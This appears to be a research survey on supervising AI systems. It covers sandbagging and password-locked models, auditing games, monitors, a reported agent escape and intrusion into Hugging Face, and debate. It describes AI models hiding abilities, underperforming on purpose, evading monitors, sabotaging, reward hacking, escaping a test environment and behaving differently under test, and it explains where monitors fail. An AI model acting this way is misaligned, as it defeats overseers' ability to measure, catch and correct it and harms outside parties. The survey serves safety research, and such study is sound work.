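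A model can sandbag because of how it was trained, even if it has no plan of its own. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer might try to remove a dangerous ability through training but only hide it. Someone might also train a model to look harmless in official tests. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from auditors.

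A test of supervision can ask three questions about a hidden ability:

1. Can supervisors draw the ability out, so that the model shows everything it can do?
2. Can they tell that the model is withholding an ability?
3. Can they notice when the model uses it?

Supervisors can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others: measuring how capable a model is, detecting that it is hiding a capability, and catching it using that capability. Suppose a company suspects that a model is hiding its skill at finding security holes. Training the model on a few solved examples raises its test score from 30% to 60%, but the company can't tell whether the model was hiding the skill or learned it from the examples. An auditor might establish that the model is holding back without finding out how good it is. A monitor that reads the model's work might catch it exploiting a security hole even though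 nobody knew it could.

### Why testers plant harmless faults

To measure how often supervisors miss a concealed ability, testers need models they know are concealing one, but ordinary models rarely provide such cases. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well, even if nobody knows the prompt. A request to translate like a professional is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary isn't, because it supplies the ability. When a model fails, a prompt that nobody has tried might still work, so testers can't easily prove that the model lacks the ability.

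Testers therefore hide an ability in a model themselves and keep a way of revealing it. They usually choose a harmless stand-in, such as mathematics or programming, because these subjects have answer keys and researchers can publish the models without giving anyone a dangerous tool. The result is informative only if the stand-in is about as hard to detect as a dangerous ability, as with the proxy failures that red teams use. To find out whether supervisors notice a model using a dangerous ability, testers can have it attempt sabotage in a copy of a real system, where it can't do damage.

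### Drawing out a hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Testers can use the password to measure a model's full ability, but the people trying to draw out that ability don't have the password. In the programming experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter one.

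When tasks called for long answers, training a locked model on a single good solution often restored most of its hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on good solutions to one group of problems also unlocked the model's ability on others. When the researchers had no good solutions but could recognise a right answer, reinforcement learning often worked too, as long as the starting examples weren't too poor.

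Greenblatt and colleagues warned that training might be unreliable if no one could demonstrate a task as well as the model could secretly do it. In 2026 Ryd and colleagues tested a version of this problem using supervisors weaker than the model. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes the study, by researchers from the MATS programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic.

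A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers when its instructions told it to, which it did up to 90% of the time. A blue team then tried to restore its performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming. The blue team had two weak supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the even weaker Llama 3.1-8B, plus ten answers that it knew were right. These are the results that The Decoder reports:

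| Training by the blue team | Full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating Llama 3.1-8B's answers | 40% on mathematics |
| Imitating the ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, scored by a weak supervisor | Almost no real gains on mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning alone, on the ten verified answers | Failed |
| Imitating a weak supervisor, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1-8B |

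Reinforcement learning alone failed with both sources of reward. When a weak supervisor gave the scores, the model learned to write more convincing wrong answers. Scoring against the ten verified answers prevented this, but the model so rarely tried a right answer that training had nothing to reward. Suppose a sandbagging model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes eight attempts at each of ten questions, the chance of even one right answer is about 8%. If imitating a mediocre supervisor first raises its success rate to 30%, about 24 of the 80 attempts will earn a reward.

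This is the exception that Greenblatt and Shlegeris allowed for when they argued that training would push a model to show its full ability. The remedy seems easy to apply, since even a weak teacher can train a model to stop answering wrongly. But training the model to imitate just ten verified answers worked almost as well as the two-stage method, so a supervisor who can get a few reliable answers may gain little from the second stage.

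The red team knew how the blue team would train the model and could prepare for it, which makes the recovery more impressive. But the study's limits weaken the result. Brief, specialised training may have produced a shallower kind of sandbagging than a model would develop by itself. The tasks were short, while an AI agent on a long project would have many more opportunities to do subtly bad work. The tests also didn't separate deliberate failures from honest ones.

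The most serious limit is that the model must not be able to tell training from real use. When it could, recovery with the weaker supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, imitation reduced the sandbagging, but reinforcement learning then brought part of it back because the model learned to answer correctly only during training.

The imitation stage may also stop working as models change. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* notes that future models may reason in ways that are hard to imitate, perhaps without words.

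Ryd and colleagues could calculate these percentages because they knew how well the model performed when it wasn't sandbagging. A company testing its own model wouldn't know this. If the model's score rose with training and then levelled off, the company couldn't tell whether training had recovered 99% of the model's ability or 36%.

### Telling that a model is holding back

In a blind audit, one team plants a fault in a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. Anthropic researchers ran one in 2025 on a model they had trained to exploit errors in its reward and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. The audit also did not measure the false alarm rate, because no team examined a model without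 a planted fault.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published an audit later that year in which only two of the red team's five models sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose. The red team had given some of the other three odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to see whether the auditors would mistake these for sandbagging. For comparison, the auditors also had a small model that they knew did not sandbag.

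The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 solved examples per task. The last two columns show how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Behaviour | Before training access | After training access |
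|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified a model correctly if they gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or an honest model at most 50%. They got one model right before they could train the models and two right afterwards. Calling every model honest would have got three right. In their first report, the auditors said they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence because of the scoring rules, but exaggeration doesn't explain why they trusted a sandbagger.

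Auditors' expectations can cause false alarms. Yew was the same small model the auditors had for comparison, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. They expected a bigger model to do better, so Yew's ordinary mistakes seemed deliberate. An AI tool that reviewed transcripts for them made a similar error about Baobab, calling its score of 49.9% on a science test suspicious partly because it was so close to 50%.

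The auditors had done better in a practice game with simpler models. They caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other and raised no false alarms. If Taylor and colleagues had stopped there, reading transcripts would have looked fairly effective. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on how hard the red team tries.

Training on a single correct solution was the auditors' best method, and it exposed Cedar's concealed capabilities. They ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points. However, the training also raised Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points, even though Baobab wasn't concealing any capabilities. Oak's gain would have been misleading too, because the password raised its score by only 13 points and the rest was presumably an ordinary benefit of training.

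Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the tested task as a precaution. This makes sense if the developer only wants to know how dangerous a model could be. The training is much less useful for finding out whether the model was deceptive, since a model that stops hiding one ability may still be hiding others.

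The auditors also had better evidence than they used. They had trained probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as Baobab's double negatives. The auditors couldn't find a good way to correct for this, so they didn't rely on the probes and trusted Cedar.

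### Automated audits

An audit with human teams is hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, and made one model for each combination. This gave four models per behaviour and 56 in total.

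The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of every run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model checked whether any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| Tools or models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only, all models | 35.5% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Internal steering towards honesty, all models | 22.3% |
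| Average over tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average over tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second model to produce many varied prompts for the agent. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped on some of the easier models, but made the agent slightly less successful on average on the better-concealed ones. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing only on the easy group would have made several tools look useful even though they didn't help with the hard group.

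The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. With conversation alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, but two of the prompt-generating tools raised that to 15. Another behaviour was giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally, so an auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic could not see it.

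Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right clue without improving the audit. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool that reads the model's internal activity showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about coding. The human auditors had similar trouble with the probes. Testers should therefore measure whether a tool changes the auditor's conclusion, as well as whether its output contains a clue.

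The success rates reflect lenient scoring, since an auditor gets ten guesses and needs only one to be right. A company that received ten accusations about its model would have to investigate them all, and most or all would be false. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour. Testers could measure false alarms by including unmodified models and letting the agent answer that it found nothing.

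The models may also have been easier to audit than real ones, since brief training on a single behaviour tends to leave clear traces inside a model. Most of the 14 behaviours are habits rather than hidden abilities. A habit such as flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, but a model can hide an ability by never using it.

### How many trials a detection rate needs

Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. A short calculation shows how many more they would need. If supervisors miss a planted fault with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance that they catch all $n$ faults is $(1-p)^n$. Testers can rule out any value of $p$ that would make a perfect record less than 5% likely, so the highest miss rate they can't rule out is:

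$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well when $n$ is about 30 or more. With 300 trials and no misses, the 95% confidence bound is almost exactly 1%.

| Faults planted, all caught | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if the auditors had caught both Cedar and Oak, their true miss rate could have been as high as 78%. In 300 trials, a single miss would raise the upper bound on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

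The trials have to be independent. If testers plant one fault in a model and an auditor finds it in all 300 examinations, this shows that the auditor can reliably find that fault, but not that it can find others. The AuditBench agent made 896 attempts with each set of tools, but these involved only 14 behaviours, so the results are much weaker evidence about a fifteenth behaviour than 896 independent trials would be.

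The bound also applies only to faults like those the testers planted. If a red team thought of all 300 in an afternoon, the 1% figure does not apply to a fault that a capable model spent a month developing.

A 1% miss rate can still be too high if a model gets many chances. A model that makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of going unnoticed, has a 63% chance of getting at least one past its supervisors. The risk is lower if supervisors shut the model down as soon as they catch an attempt, because it may not get to make the rest.

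### Noticing an ability in use

A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reads a model's work and flags suspicious behaviour. It may be shown only the model's actions, only its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts), or everything.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores monitors by the share of bad cases they flag (the true positive rate, or TPR) and the share of harmless cases they leave alone (the true negative rate, or TNR). It combines these into the square of their geometric mean, which is the same as their product:

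$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless cases. Flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.25 on average, so a monitor must score higher than that to show that it distinguishes bad cases from harmless ones better than chance.

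Testers need to know what the model did to find out whether a monitor is right. In some tests, OpenAI changes the task, for instance by adding a hint, and asks the monitor whether the change affected the model's answer. In others, OpenAI asks the monitor which steps the model took on a problem with only a few possible solutions, or whether the model's output has a property that testers can check, such as cheating on a programming task.

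On September 3, 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. When the two models' reasoning was equally long, much of the gap closed, but not all. Monitors that saw everything also did worse with Astra for most output lengths. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, so the monitor had trouble detecting the opinion's influence.

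Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the improvement was real, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged a hint it had used. But in one test of concealed wrongdoing, monitors did better only because Astra hid a violation more clumsily, and OpenAI says it was no less inclined to hide it. A monitoring score therefore depends on the monitored model's skill at concealment as well as the monitor's skill at detection, and it may fall as the monitored model becomes more competent.

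Some of the detailed results rest on very few cases. In one test, the difference between the two models came mainly from two bad actions that the monitor missed. OpenAI leaves out some results if there are fewer than three bad cases, but a monitor that catches three out of three could still have a miss rate of 63%. The main comparison used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models being compared, as the monitor. It may follow reasoning in its own style more easily, so repeating the comparison with another company's monitor would be a useful check.

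OpenAI also tested monitors by instructing Astra to secretly carry out sabotage, such as switching off monitoring, while doing a normal coding task in a simulated copy of OpenAI's internal services. Testers removed the sabotage instructions from the record before the monitor read it. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that were given only the model's reasoning. A monitor that read the full record and was set to flag anything suspicious missed almost none of the sabotage.

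The monitoring system that OpenAI uses did less well by a stricter standard, which counts only immediate alerts to the security team. The system sorts problems by priority and sends these alerts only for the top priority, which Astra sometimes avoided. A report on a monitor should therefore say what counts as catching a bad action, since a flag that someone reads a week later may come too late.

OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag, could underperform without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. These tests measure what Astra can do, not how often it would do so unprompted. But the system card mentions some cases in which Astra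 tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not do.

Another of OpenAI's tests gives early warning by measuring whether a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can control its reasoning this well may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to sabotage that takes little thought.

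*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler measurement that needs no planted wrongdoing. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Developers can easily repeat this whenever they change how they train a model. But Astra's answers to the health questions show that reasoning can look complete and still omit what influenced the answer. Emmons and colleagues accept that their method can't replace tests with models that are trying to evade detection.

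### When almost every flag is a false alarm

A monitor with excellent scores may still produce flags that are nearly all wrong, because bad actions are much rarer in real use than in tests. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor flags 99% of bad actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would produce these results:

| | Actions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 99 |
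| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, or about one in 100. If the same monitor were tested on equal numbers of bad and harmless actions, 99 in every 100 of its flags would be correct. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases because the score doesn't depend on how common bad actions are.

If a person spent five minutes on each flag, checking them all would take more than 800 hours. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 99 out of 100 flags may also start to dismiss flags without checking them.

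A second monitor can review every flag to remove false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will keep about 98 of the 99 real flags and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about half of the remaining flags will be real. But AI models often make the same mistakes, and if these two do, the second monitor will remove far fewer false alarms.

The company could also look for a single monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, so that about half of its flags would be real. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor is that good, the company would need around 30,000 harmless trials without a false alarm. Harmless trials are much easier to collect than bad actions because ordinary use constantly produces them, although someone still has to confirm that they are harmless.

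### How OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the agents weren't concealing what they could do in the way a sandbagging model would. The case shows how a real supervision procedure, including its staff, performed when models used a dangerous ability in a way nobody intended. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

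| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that it needn't stop |
| July 5 | A second alert leads staff to a serious break-in on an internal server, which they take offline |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
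| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A third alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved |

OpenAI traced the intrusion about a day after the July 19 alert. By then, nine days had passed since the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems, four since Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and 23 since the June 27 alert. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

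On June 27, the monitoring tool flagged the activity and staff correctly identified its source, but they didn't treat it as a reason to stop the test. An evaluation that measured only whether the monitoring tools raised an alert would have counted this as a success. After July 5, staff repaired the server, but the managers responsible for incident response still didn't know how extensively the agents were communicating.

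The alert that finally led to the discovery was about separate activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems on July 19, not about Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. Without that activity, the search might have taken longer.

OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on a set of records from the incident, and says the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose those records because it already knew something had gone wrong. To judge how useful the system would have been in June, we would also need to know how many harmless tests it would have flagged in the same week, and whether staff would have acted on the flags.

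Companies could test the whole response with unannounced drills, planting a harmless imitation of an attack in their own test environment and recording how long staff take to notice it, identify the source and stop it. Drills are expensive, so a company will probably run only a few. Even if staff stopped the attack within an hour in all of ten independent drills, their true rate of failing to do so could be as high as 26%.

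## When test results can be trusted in real use

An unannounced drill tests a company's own staff on its own systems. Most tests of supervision are much further removed from real use. Suppose debate lets a judge catch 90% of a model's wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a company wants to use the same method on a newer model that designs drug trials. It can expect a similar catch rate only if four things are true:

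1. Judging trial designs is like judging mathematics.
2. The newer model is no further ahead of its judge than the tested model was.
3. The model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.
4. The judge's mistakes don't follow a pattern that a model could exploit.

A red team that tests for local adequacy needs fewer of these assumptions, but a company can rarely repeat that work for every use of a model.

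### From mathematics to work without clear answers

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics because it has answer keys, but they hope to use debate on "fuzzy tasks", where no program can check success. Most real work is at least partly fuzzy. For example, a program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether another engineer could maintain it.

They expect debate to help with such work for several reasons. A policy can often persuade a judge more easily than it can do the task, so reward hacking is an even bigger problem when the judge's opinion alone decides the reward. They also suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training counteracts this. A critic counteracted it in their experiments, and the argument does not depend on the subject being mathematics.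 Developers will probably need AI judges for fuzzy tasks anyway, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. People would then design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

This argument gives good reason to think fuzzy tasks need something like debate, but weaker reason to think debate will work on them. If a critic says that a proof drops a minus sign in line 6, the judge can redo the line, but there is nothing to recalculate if the critic says that a drug trial is too demanding for its patients. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when judges checked the critic's claims, so it may help less where the claims are hard to check.

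Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgements or ambiguous answers. They also can't fully explain why debate kept their judge reliable, or why accuracy levelled off below the level achieved with the answer key, so it is hard to know which features of mathematics the result depends on. They have further doubts because the critics mixed real objections with capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws.

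Some older evidence, from 2024, suggests that debates fail for different reasons on different tasks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examined 24 debates that its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other 12 used questions that test for common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient interpretation. A current judge would probably make fewer logical errors, but that would not resolve the ambiguity in the questions.

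Even in subjects with clear answers, deciding whether a model did a task as intended can be much less clear-cut than checking its answer, and supervisors of fuzzy work have to make that decision all the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looks at solutions to science problems that reach the correct answer without using the skill the problem is meant to test. For example, a model might find a number by repeatedly halving an interval when the problem calls for mathematical analysis. Every step in these solutions is correct, so when a checker that looked for faulty steps flagged a solution, it had found a shortcut only about 42% of the time. Given the same 300 solutions, judges from the Gemini and Claude families each flagged about 26% as shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

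A more direct test would use fuzzy tasks whose outcomes become known later. Testers could have a judge rate the maintainability of old code, with and without a critic, then compare the ratings with how much trouble engineers later had changing it.

### When the model gets further ahead

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how supervision holds up as the gap in ability widens. They turned supervision into games between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Models of varying ability played each other in both roles, and the researchers used the results to give every model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where they predict who will win. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is:

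$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The Guard has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind.

The researchers then compared each rating with the model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and level off once extra ability can't help, as in noughts and crosses. The slope of the rising part shows how much each side gains from being more capable.

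| Game | The supervisor's task | Which side gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after three rounds | Supervisor | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | Supervisor | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Supervisor | 9.4% |

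Debate scores far higher than the other games partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a supervisor who played the other games at random would almost never win. The debate result is only about 3% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

These estimates already assume the best use of nested supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point rating advantage in a game when both sides are equally capable, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. The aim is to supervise a Houdini whose general ability is 800 points higher than the first Guard's.

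| Steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Each smaller step is safer, but too many of them add up to a large risk. If the Houdini has the advantage when both sides are equally capable, a single step appears to be best.

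The slopes, which show how much each side's performance improves with its capability, are probably the most useful result. In debate and Wargames, more capable supervisors won more often, while more capable attackers gained almost nothing. A developer could look for supervision methods with the same pattern. The slopes need careful interpretation, though, because attackers can improve without getting better at avoiding detection. In the code game, stronger attackers did better because they produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no more likely to go unnoticed than weaker attackers' working backdoors.

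The percentages are much less useful as predictions. The strongest attackers won barely half their code games even against the weakest supervisors, so the 10.0% seems to come from extending the fitted lines to models stronger than any tested. The models deceived because the researchers prompted them to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The researchers also never ran a chain of supervisors. The formula treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that one supervisor misses could make the next supervisor worse.

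Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will eventually give an estimate of the chance that powerful AI escapes human control. That estimate would also have to account for how often people take the risk. For example, if supervision has a 5% chance of failing with each new model, it has slightly less than a 50% chance of holding for 14 models in a row.

How well debate works with a more capable model may also depend on whether the judge can adapt. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a toy experiment in which agents try to influence how a judge classifies an image. When the judge was frozen, consultancy became less accurate as the agent became more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate. When the researchers trained the judges against the agents, the two methods did about equally well. With the frozen judge, debate was only slightly more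 accurate than combining the judge's verdicts on randomly masked versions of the image, so the opposing agent may have helped by averaging out the judge's quirks without exposing any lies.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, leaving little bad work for the supervision to catch, or it might do whatever it thinks the testers are looking for.

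In late 2026, OpenAI reported a study that compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in similar cases from real use. Models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in the tests, though one might expect models to be more careful when they know someone is checking. OpenAI calls this somewhat surprising and thinks that a model's beliefs about what the test measures help explain it. For example, a model that thinks a blocked task is a test of persistence might try harder to get around the block.

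The tests were still useful for comparing models, because models that scored better also tended to behave better in real use. Suppose model A ignores 20% of warnings in a test and 8% in use, while model B ignores 10% in the test and 4% in use. A developer can rely on the test to choose B, but a safety case based on the test results would overstate how often both models ignore warnings in use.

In this example the error is on the cautious side. That may not be true of other behaviours, and OpenAI's summary gives no figures for the size of the difference. Hiding sabotage is also very different from respecting a warning, because a model hiding sabotage would have an obvious reason to behave better when observed.

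Testers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue the same ones. For agents that use tools, a separate model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the original files and a record of the original session. An imitated response that doesn't quite fit can still reveal the test, and later models get better at noticing such errors, so testers have to keep checking that old tests still predict behaviour in real use.

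Watching a model in real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests but can miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks on average, a company would need to watch about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, even with a monitor that never missed. When a safeguard blocks an action, the company also can't see what the model would have done next.

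OpenAI therefore also uses auditor agents, which keep changing a task until the model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Audits like these can show that a failure is possible, but the tasks are too unusual to show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

### Judges who make the same mistake every time

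A policy can't exploit random errors, as the simulated monitors showed, and adding judges makes these errors rarer. Seven independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict 87% of the time. If all seven make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

Systematic errors could be especially damaging in long debates. Suppose an argument could rest on any of 1,000 small claims, and the judge is reliably wrong about ten of them. The judge is 99% accurate on a randomly chosen claim, but a dishonest debater can build the argument so that its only false claim is one of those ten. The judge will then side with the dishonest debater even if the opponent challenges that claim.

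According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win in this kind of debate. Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists many possible causes of systematic human error, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds that people disagree about values. Careful people disagree too, so a more careful judge can't remove that problem.

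Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can exploit human biases in a debate. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, one of whom was the culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use technical jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to anchor the judge. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

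The experiment probably overstates how much the rhetoric would sway judges in a real debate. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. But a model trained for months could find much stronger tricks than these. If both debaters use the same tricks, the effects may cancel out in the verdicts, but training would still reward each debater for the tricks as well as for being right.

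AI judges make systematic errors too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve, so most of the remaining errors were misses rather than false alarms. Judges like these would be most lenient where the policy's ability most exceeds theirs, so a wider gap would bring more errors and make them more predictable.

Adding more AI judges has helped little so far. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge juries from its five best judges. The juries were right 88.8% to 89.6% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. They gained so little because the best judges shared most of their mistakes.

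Carro and colleagues found that the diversity of a group of judges mattered more than its size. They gave judges true or false beliefs about a topic, had them read a debate, and then had them discuss it in groups of seven. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, though this change could be chance. In mixed groups, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among the copies, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, while in mixed groups they were more likely to give up a wrong one. The judges in mixed groups differed in both model and persona, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

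### A safety case for debate

Someone who wants to rely on debate has to combine all this evidence into a single argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outlined one in 2025, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It covers an AI agent that does alignment research inside an AI company and is not extremely superhuman. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument has four main claims:

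1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent stays honest in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate a few mistakes.

Experiments have partly tested whether training makes an agent good at debate. Kenton and colleagues showed that a model can improve through debate, but a model could also hold back by never trying certain strategies, so that training never rewards them. The safety case needs an exploration guarantee, which rules this out. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, critics that had learned to withhold an ability were slow to recover it, so ordinary training may not provide this guarantee.

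Researchers have studied the link between good debating and honesty the most, with mixed results. Debate produced more accurate answers in mathematics, but the critics often bluffed, and nobody has properly tested arguments with hidden flaws. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as another weak point and discusses changes to debate that might partly compensate for it.

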